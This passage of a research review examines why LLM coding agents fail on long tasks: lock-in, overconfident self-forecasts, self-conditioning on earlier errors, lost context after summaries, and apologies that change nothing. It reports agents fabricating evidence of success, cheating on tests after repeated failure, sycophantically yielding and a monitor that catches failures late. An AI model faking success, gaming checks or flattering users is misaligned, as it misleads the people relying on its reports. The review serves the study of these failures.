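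Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, reached a compatible result with a different scheme. They classified 6,967 mistakes by kind and by whether each was a new fault or the consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common kind, but only 35% of them were new faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 75% of mistakes about tools and the environment. A rejected command therefore often results from a mistaken belief formed several steps earlier, and correcting only the command leaves that belief in place. The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams took most of their Terminal-Bench runs from the same public collection.

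### What agents do after lock-in

Few agents stop once a run has locked in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the rest of each failed run by the activity that took up most of it. They treat all steps after lock-in as waste, and they also calculated each activity's share of those steps.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
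| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem is the closest of these to the failure defined earlier. The agent knows something is wrong and keeps trying to fix it, but has misdiagnosed the cause. Each repair may make sense given that diagnosis, which probably helps to explain why these runs are the longest. Agents that repeat one approach take almost as many steps per run.

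Calling the checks a waste seems harsh. They couldn't rescue the run, but a check that exposes the error would let the agent report that the task had failed.

Agents make mistakes in successful runs too. In 71% of these runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, usually quickly. The median successful recovery took 5 steps, while the median failed attempt took 12. Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, and did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed ones.

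That gap probably overstates the difference in how agents treat evidence. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first signal often arrives after that. Even so, the agent in the `sudo` run received the same message four times and drew the wrong conclusion from it at least the first three times.

Fabricated success, in which the agent backs a claim of completion with fake evidence, appeared in 26% of failed runs. The table shows only 15% because it counts each run's main activity, and fabrication often accompanied a different one. In 84% of cases fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median case began exactly at lock-in. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The order of events supports this inference, but the median may fall exactly at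 lock-in partly because of how the runs were labelled. An agent that fakes a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one, so a person looking for the point of no return would naturally choose the step where the faking began.

### An attempt to catch the error in real time

All these labels rely on knowing how the run ended. To test whether a monitor could spot the trouble earlier, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portion of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They did this for 2,659 portions from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

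When the detector raised an alarm on a run, it was correct 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Its median lead time was zero, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked normal. They raised the detection rate from 15% to 32% for false premises and from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements. For problems with the environment, which tend to produce visible errors, the rate rose only from 38% to 42%. In the `cd` run, for example, writing web pages in `/app` looks normal unless the observer knows that the pages belong somewhere else.

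The agents had the full task in front of them, so missing instructions can't explain why they noticed so little. Rahman and colleagues found that when an agent's first mistake caused no visible breakage, the agent caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of their failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct in isolation.

### What "confident" means here

People often describe such an agent as confidently wrong. This can mean that it words its statements assertively, that it gives a high probability of success when asked, or that it acts on a belief without checking it. An agent can do any of these without the others. In the published excerpt of the `cd` run, the agent never claimed to have reached the repository, but it sent commands that made sense only there. In the `sudo` run, the agent's wording became more certain within three steps, going from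 "It seems" to "I lack permissions" to "I'm blocked", although the results in between were evidence against this.

Zhao and colleagues' results support only the claim that agents often act without checking, because the study didn't score the agents' wording or ask them for probabilities. Several other teams have asked agents for a numerical estimate of their chances of success, to test whether agents also overrate those chances.

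In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models' stated probabilities of success predict their behaviour. They offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they had stated. The models made poor decisions mainly because they overestimated their chances of success.

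### How well agents predict their own success

Researchers judge these forecasts in two ways. If p̂ᵢ is the stated probability of success on task *i*, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over *N* tasks

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success for every task and succeeds in 70% of them has an overconfidence of zero, but no one can use its forecasts to distinguish the tasks that will fail. The second measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

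Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents on 100 tasks that required changes to real software projects. One agent wrote the change, and a second agent running the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. The estimates also barely distinguished correct changes from incorrect ones, with discrimination scores between 0.51 and 0.58.

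Agents that had seen only the task and the existing code were slightly better at telling successes from failures, although the differences were small enough to be chance. In one task, an agent that had not seen any solution put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting that nobody could look up. A second agent saw a finished change that looked tidy and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed. The plausible code seems to have made the second agent less alert to the assumption about the setting's name, which the first agent had identified as the main risk.

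Asking for estimates of success during a task gives conflicting results. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a forecast after every tool call on 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The question may account for part of this difference, since Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate assessor to consider, among other things, whether the agent showed signs of confusion. The falling estimates gave little warning of failure, because they fell about as far in successful runs as in failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long web-research tasks, where signs of uncertainty early in a run did not predict failure.

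Most newer models still overrate their work:

- Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to score their own reconstructions of existing programs from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, in several cases in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.
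- Suvarna and colleagues asked for forecasts before the start of terminal tasks. GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 points too optimistic, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B 38 to 41 points. On one task both models forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.
- In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 for Gemini 4 Argon.

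Claude Opus 5 is an exception. In the tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, it mostly scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. But its estimates were still unreliable on its worst work. On one large program, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70%, and the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Other recent models are also poor at recognising a correct result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that coding agents judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time.

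The wording of the question has some effect on the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told assessors to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One assessor, which would otherwise have approved a one-line change, traced the code further and found that another function would discard the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work alike, and did not make the model better at distinguishing them. Training may have a larger effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on the outcomes of text games and web-shopping tasks, and its discrimination between successful and failed runs rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But in two of the three environments, the length of the run and of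 the model's output predicted failure at least as well.

All these forecasts concern the task as a whole. None of the teams asked an agent how sure it was of a particular premise, such as being in the right folder, and then looked at whether doubtful agents checked more often. The evidence that agents overrate their work is consistent with the evidence that they act on false premises, but it is still a guess that one causes the other.

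### Hindsight, missing runs and absent users

Zhao and colleagues chose each decisive error after seeing how the run ended, which can make a step that was reasonable at the time look like an obvious mistake. Rahman and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence then available. They found that trouble built up gradually in about 43% of failed runs, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run, so some of the steps they identified may be only part of a gradual decline.

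Their annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the three marks (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels, and people then reviewed every draft. Two reviewers who start from the same suggestion are likely to agree more than two who label from scratch. When Rahman and colleagues tested the same model on failed Terminal-Bench runs, it picked the exact step of the first mistake in only 24.6% of them, though the first mistake isn't always the decisive one.

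Lock-in has a different weakness, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They count a run as locked in if they saw no recovery, even if recovery was still possible. The agent in the `cd` run could have copied its finished pages into the repository even after Git's error message. Restarting a run several times from its supposed point of no return would show how often an agent can still recover. Dokme and colleagues did something similar in *SecondChance* by restoring environments to the moment after an error, but Zhao and colleagues had only one run for each combination of task, model and harness.

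The sample also leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Infrastructure problems caused most of the abnormal endings, but an agent stuck in a loop is likely to run out of time. The 15% figure for agents that repeat one approach may therefore be too low.

Terminal-Bench also has no user to object during a run. The agent gets its instructions at the start, and after that it can learn of a mistake only from the terminal. A developer watching the `cd` run could have typed "wrong folder" at step 7, but these runs can't show whether the agent would then have moved the files, or apologised and kept writing pages in `/app`.

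## Why an agent repeats a mistake it has been told about

In the timeout example, the agent apologises and then repeats the useless edit. Training that favours agreeable replies may explain the apology, but not the second edit.

Four explanations are plausible. The errors already in the context may make similar errors more likely. The model may overlook an error in its own words that it would catch in someone else's. The reason for a choice, or the user's correction, may no longer be in the context. Or the user may have said that something is wrong without saying why, so the agent keeps working from its old diagnosis. Several of these can apply to the same run, but they call for different remedies.

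### Earlier errors in the context

A language model writes by producing a likely continuation of its context, and after a series of mistakes that may be another mistake. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of this, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered a question wrongly and then made further false claims to justify the answer. ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so most of the mistakes didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

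Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect with a task that requires almost no thought. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If D[kₜ] is the number for the word on turn *t*, the new total is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ].

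An answer counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if an earlier error made that total wrong.

Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

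Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not self-condition (become more likely to err after seeing their own errors), even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. This is encouraging for current coding agents, most of which reason this way, but the models' task was to keep a running total, which isn't much like debugging. Each turn gave them a new word to look up, whereas an agent that has failed to fix a bug has to try the same problem again. Also, nobody told the models that their earlier answers were wrong.

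Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to debugging in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem with a failed attempt at it, and compared the results with those from the problem alone. The failed attempt hurt stronger models much less. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's hardly changed. On another set of problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% and Gemini 3 Pro's didn't change.

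Labelling the failed attempt as wrong and warning the model not to copy it did not remove its influence. In a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, its new solutions were still more similar in structure to the failed one than solutions written without seeing it were. When the models had themselves correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, Nemotron models recovered some or all of their lost accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it had not seen the attempt. A model can therefore recognise an error and still be influenced by it, which is close to what users see when an agent admits a mistake and repeats it.

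The best evidence on agents comes from *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), which used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The researchers paused runs and added failed commands and their error messages to the history, without changing the state of the house or the number of actions left. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Three harmless turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so only about a third of the drop from three failures came from the added text being a record of failure, and the rest came from there being more text.

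Past errors can also help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The gap may exist because some types of error are easier to recover from. Still, an error followed by its fix gives the model an example of correction to copy, unlike an error followed only by an apology.

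In the timeout example, the context contains an edit to `settings.py` and a claim that the problem is solved. If these records cause the agent to repeat its mistake, each failed edit makes another edit to that file more likely. Deleting the records should then help, even if the agent learns nothing new about the cause of the timeout.

Repeated failure can also lead to a different kind of error. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, without implying that the model feels anything. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Artificially strengthening this pattern made such cheating more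 common, while strengthening the pattern for "calm" made it less common. This may help explain why some agents fake success after repeated failures. It doesn't explain why an agent would repeat an honest mistake, since the model in these tests changed its approach.

### Errors in the model's own words

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the error was "1 + 1 is 3". The model corrected it when the user wrote it, but ended its turn without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

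Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's, but 21% when it is its own, has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.21/0.60). The average across 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it.

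The cause seems to be training. Typical instruction data consists of polished answers. In most of the datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

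Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors in practice. Of the errors that models made naturally and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when shown them as someone else's. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share that the models knew enough to catch. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Tsui's tests also differed from a coding session in that the models were still in the middle of a reply and nobody had complained. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked models to check their reasoning, which contained a planted false claim. In some conditions, they presented the same claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. This raised the rate at which models named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of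 model and subject. General warnings didn't help. One model rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases after a plain request to check its work, in 3.3% after a warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, and in 70% when the claim appeared as a stored memory.

However, Chen and colleagues scored only whether the model named the error, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. The new label led models to acknowledge the error more often but barely changed the accuracy of their final answers. These results don't show that a coding agent will repair its code if a user quotes its claim back to it.

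The bias also appears when models judge code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate patches (proposed code changes) for real software projects. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with a discrimination score of 0.99. When the model had written the patch in its previous turn, the score fell to 0.92, mainly because the model rated its own broken patches too highly. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. More hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, so Tsui's finding that reasoning models have only a small blind spot may not apply to judging finished code.

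*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add a series of features to a project, found that agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. The tests that revealed those failures were hidden from the agents, so this figure alone doesn't show that agents are bad at noticing their own errors. But when one of an agent's own tests failed, the agent usually dismissed the result.

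Having a different model review the work isn't always better than having the same model do it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own failed solutions to programming problems and broke 6 working ones. When it reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Opus 4.7 fixed 3 of its own solutions and broke 3. The reviewer's ability evidently matters as well as its independence.

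In the timeout example, the agent itself wrote that the timeout is now 60. If having written the claim makes the agent less likely to question it, the agent should be more likely to question the same claim when it appears to come from a colleague, even with no new facts.

### Reasons and corrections that drop out of the context

An agent can also repeat a mistake because the text that would have prevented it is no longer in the conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning there, so the model can later read why it made an edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes the effects of a bug that interfered with this.

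A bug in March cleared the agent's old reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn disappeared too. The agent could still see its actions, but it had less and less record of why it had taken them. Anthropic says this caused the repetition and odd tool choices that users had reported.

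The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause. A user watching an agent repeat itself could not have known that the harness was deleting text.

The postmortem doesn't report how much more often agents repeated themselves, and for part of the period the lower default reasoning effort was also in place. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of losing reasoning depends on the model and on when the reasoning is removed. The researchers removed old reasoning just before the harness summarised the context. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that the bug affected, did no worse. In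 those runs the agent lost its reasoning only when the context filled up and received a summary in its place, whereas the bug removed reasoning on every turn without replacing it.

Summaries can also lose what the user has told the agent. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and checked which of 269 user instructions were kept in the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A correction such as "don't change `settings.py`, it has no effect" is an instruction about what to leave alone.

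The losses accumulate because the harness writes each new summary from the previous one. In a separate test where the task had three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to search for it. A summary also rewords the agent's situation, which can make a guess look like a settled fact.

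None of this proves that lost corrections cause many repeated mistakes. Salle and colleagues measured which instructions disappeared from real sessions, but not what the agents did afterwards. In their test with rules against cheating, agents began to cheat before the first summary, so losing the rules could not have started the cheating.

Suppose that, early in a long version of the timeout session, the user explains that `settings_local.py` overrides `settings.py`. Forty steps later, a summary includes the goal of 60 seconds and the edit to `settings.py` but leaves out the user's explanation. The agent then returns to `settings.py`, and the user reasonably feels ignored. If lost context is the cause, the repetition should begin after a summary or an interruption and stop once the missing information is restored. Lost context can't explain the original five-step run, because nothing was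 missing from the agent's context.

### A complaint that does not name the cause

Suppose an agent changes the timeout in `settings.py`, but a second file overrides that value. When the user reports "It is still 30", the agent learns that its repair failed but not why. If it still assumes that `settings.py` controls the timeout, it can sensibly conclude that something was wrong with its edit and redo it more carefully. This explains the repeated mistake without assuming a flaw in the agent's memory or self-criticism.

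*LiveWorkspace* (2026) shows how much the wording of feedback can matter. GPT-5.2 had to write code that reproduced a web page's design. Given descriptions of the target page and its current attempt, it fixed 11.8% of the differences in one round. Adding an explicit list of the differences, which the model could in principle have worked out from the two descriptions, raised this to 46.3%. Linking each difference to a place in the code raised it to 53.8%.

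Vague feedback seems to work for faults visible on the surface. In two case studies from *Asuka-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a web application and then received one round of brief comments. Each time, it fixed three of four defects. One remaining defect required it to work out where a profit curve changes sign. It mistook the other, a missing thumbnail image, for a label problem.

Models respond similarly to warnings about security flaws. In a case study from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), a model received only a vulnerability scanner's warning about a flaw that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The model made a superficial change, tidying up the file paths, whereas feedback that explained the problem led to more reliable repairs. Asking models to write the explanation themselves helped only those that already explained such flaws well, which is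 consistent with diagnosis being the difficult part.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) extended an earlier experiment to Java and found that simple feedback worked about as well as messages from the compiler or from failed tests. Some of the planted bugs were probably obvious from the code, and the test messages gave little guidance. Detail should matter most when the cause is somewhere the agent hasn't looked, as in the timeout example.

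An agent may also keep its diagnosis because it remembers the reason for it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered a correct design but chose one that could overwrite data it was supposed to preserve. Its code failed two of 69 tests. In another run, the agent had to report its choice in the role of an advisor before writing any code. It reconsidered, and its code passed all 69 tests. This is one example, but it complicates the case for keeping all of an agent's reasoning in the context. Remembering a good reason protects the agent from repeating a mistake, but if the reason is bad, the agent can use it to approve the same mistake again.

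If the agent keeps failing because the user's complaint is uninformative, it should succeed once the user writes "`settings_local.py` overrides that value", with the rest of the conversation unchanged. Repeating "still 30" more forcefully should help little.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations make different predictions about what would stop the repetition:

| Explanation | Start a fresh conversation | Present the agent's claim as someone else's | Restore missing text | Name the cause |
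|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors in the context | Helps | Little effect, since the errors remain | No effect | Helps, perhaps only partly |
| Blind spot for its own errors | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Lost reasons or corrections | No help unless the user supplies them again | No effect | Helps | Helps if the lost text contained the cause |
| Uninformative complaint | Helps only if the agent happens to find the cause | Little effect | No effect | Helps |

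Naming the cause is usually the best thing a user can do, but it is a poor test of why the agent repeats the mistake, because it could work under any of the four explanations. The user also has to know the cause already.

A fresh conversation is only slightly more informative. It removes the old errors, the agent's authorship, the old diagnosis and a large amount of text together, so if the agent then succeeds, we can't tell which of them mattered. A fresh start also doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models reviewed their work better in a new session than by reviewing it twice in the old one. But the two conditions also used different review languages, and *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) notes that a reanalysis could not settle whether the new session was better than a single review in the old one.

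More precise tests change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues compared failed turns with harmless turns of equal length. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a similar method for conversations. It keeps the user's messages, replaces each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and has the model write its final reply again. A further control accounts for the shorter history. Tests of a coding agent would also need identical files at the start of each comparison, which a researcher could ensure by restoring the project to its state just after the complaint.

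Deleting history also has drawbacks. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary conversations often went just as well when the model saw only one-sentence summaries of its earlier replies. But 36.4% of the user messages in those conversations made sense on their own, and a correction such as "it is still 30" rarely does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that one model relied on the record of a failed command to decide what to do next, and it also found tentative evidence from real coding sessions that removing such records was harmful.

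The most likely explanation for the short timeout run is that the complaint was uninformative. This explanation doesn't assume any special weakness in the model, and the evidence for the effects of earlier errors and of the blind spot is strongest in small models or models that don't reason before they answer. Lost context becomes more likely when a session is long enough that the harness has summarised it, or when the user has left and resumed it.

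An agent may edit `settings.py` even though the user has named `settings_local.py` and that sentence is still in the context. Since the agent had the information it needed, the remaining explanations are that the earlier edits influenced it, that it failed to question its own claim, or that it misread the message. Removing the failed edits while keeping the user's sentence would test the first explanation. Presenting the agent's claim as a colleague's, with the edits left in place, would test the second.

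## What an apology from a language model does

A person who apologises normally admits what happened, accepts responsibility and commits to acting differently. The agent in the timeout example writes the words of an apology but does not change its behaviour.

### The full apology

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology "categorical". He offers it as a standard for measuring real apologies, not as a definition, so a genuine apology may fall short of it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, set out its twelve features. A coding agent could meet only some of them with words alone:

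| What it takes to meet the feature | Features of the full apology |
|---|---|
| The right words | States the facts; names each harm without substituting a smaller one; identifies the moral principle at stake; reaches the person harmed |
| The right words from the party at fault | Accepts responsibility; has the standing to accept blame |
| Words and later conduct | Commits to reform and redress |
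| A mind or moral standing that a model may not have | Shares the principle; recognises the victim as a moral agent; regrets the act unconditionally; has sincere intentions; feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy |

An apology has to be specific about the facts. Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts*, contrasts a clear account of events with vague phrases such as "I used poor judgment". By that measure, the PocketOS agent's detailed confession was good, though it came without redress, which may have been impossible. Smith also distinguishes making a promise from keeping it, and holds that a repeat offence reduces the significance of every earlier apology. On this view, an agent that apologises for editing the wrong file and edits it again a minute later has devalued its apology.

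It is less clear with software than with people who is responsible for an error and so has standing to apologise for it. Bram Cohen reports that the editing tool in Claude's web version returned "OK" for edits that changed nothing. If a model apologises for those edits, it takes the blame for a fault that lies largely in the harness, and the user may then look for the problem in the wrong place.

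Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbots can't apologise, and that the apologies they produce are worth no more than the recorded one callers hear on hold. They argue that an apology is an act between two parties that requires first-person attitudes and the ability to decide to change. Their conclusion depends partly on whether models have anything like beliefs, and some philosophers think they do.

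They also make a more practical argument. If a chatbot is reliable, a user can learn about the world by treating its factual statements as testimony. But treating its apology as real tells the user only about an imagined speaker, unless the model apologises more for more serious errors and doesn't apologise when it has made none. An apology that followed this pattern would be useful whether or not anyone was sorry.

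Unlike a plain chatbot, a coding agent can also repair the damage. An edit to `settings_local.py` would give the user redress regardless of what the agent feels, if anything.

### Apologising without changing position

Current models don't follow that pattern well. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, by Riyadh Alnasser and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, examined how 14 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, respond when a user disputes an answer. The models answered 210 questions that called for facts, explanations or advice on subjects such as health, law and history.

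A scripted user then objected, and the model replied once more. The objections challenged the claim, the evidence for it, the model's competence or the model's right to give advice. Each kind of objection came in three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. Another language model labelled the replies, and in a sample of 320 it agreed with a human expert 97.2% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology.

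Models apologised in 33% of replies. They kept the original claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of replies without one. Models were therefore somewhat more likely to change position when they apologised, but they usually did not. Across all replies, they kept the claim in 65.0%, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept the claim in more than 85% of their apologetic replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped it in more than half of theirs. An apology is therefore better evidence of a changed position from some models than from others.

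The models were often right to keep their claims. The scripted user objected whether or not the answer was correct, and two other models judged about 96% of the first answers to factual questions to be correct. In one exchange, the model correctly said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user objected, it told the user they were right, repeated the same date, and apologised for an error it had not made. Explanations and advice have no single correct answer to check against, so nobody can say how often the models should have changed those answers.

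Some of the apologies were also little more than politeness. In *Just Apologies*, Smith (2013) objects to studies that count every "sorry" as an apology, including "I'm sorry you feel that way". The Edinburgh count includes a reply that apologised "if there was a misunderstanding" and then repeated, correctly, that oxygen has atomic number 8. A person might say the same thing while disagreeing politely.

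Apologies rose from 22.5% of replies after mildly worded objections to 42.4% after strongly worded ones, although the strong versions contained no additional evidence. Alnasser and colleagues found no corresponding rise in changed claims. They conclude that apologies mainly serve to smooth over the disagreement.

The percentages don't estimate how often coding agents apologise without repairing anything, because the models in these conversations had no tools and each faced a single objection from a scripted user who gave no evidence. A coding agent can run the program to find out who is right, and a user who reports that the timeout is still 30 is giving it evidence. The labels for changed claims were also less reliable than those for apologies, mostly because it is hard to say when a claim has been softened. The labelling model and the human expert agreed on 70.9% of the labels for changed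 claims.

### Why models apologise so readily

One likely cause is training on human preferences. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer shows people pairs of replies and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices, usually through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

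Further training then makes the language model more likely to write replies with high scores. Suppose raters choose the more apologetic of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The reward model will score that reply about 0.4 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so training will reward apologising. If the raters don't run the code, a reply that claims a repair can get the same score whether or not the repair exists.

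Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues (2024) established it as a general property of models trained on human preferences. According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary, the study found that assistants favoured agreeable replies over accurate ones, and traced this partly to biases in the preference data. Another 2024 study found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user merely asked whether they were sure.

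ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark, broadens the idea to include "social" sycophancy, in which a model avoids challenging a user's feelings, assumptions or self-image. The Edinburgh results add a variant in which the model sounds as if it has yielded but hasn't. There, 85% of replies validated the user in some way, and only 2.3% openly pushed back. Both kinds can mislead a developer, because a model that yields too easily may damage correct code, as Mao and colleagues found, and one that only sounds as if it has yielded may leave broken code in place.

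In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people pairs of chatbot replies to a user who had noticed an error, and asked which they preferred. The replies in each pair contained the same correction and differed only in the apology. One version said just "I'm sorry", another explained the cause of the error, and a third, empathic version dwelt on the harm to the user. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic version when the chatbot had given gender-biased career advice, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. If similar people rated replies for training, the wording of an apology would affect the score even when the correction was identical.

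That route is only plausible, because the experiment didn't train a model. The Edinburgh study doesn't settle the cause either, because it tested finished models and didn't compare the same model before and after preference training. Magnus and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that people often apologise in the text models imitate. Both causes probably contribute. The large differences between models of similar ability suggest that developers' training choices matter, and that developers could therefore reduce the habit.

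### When agents apologise to each other

A coding agent that apologises for an error without fixing it may not know how to fix it. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) ruled out that explanation by testing agents in a game where a single choice is enough to make amends.

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version here, both received a penalty of 2 if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. Each model played against a copy of itself:

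1. The researchers told both agents how the previous round had ended.
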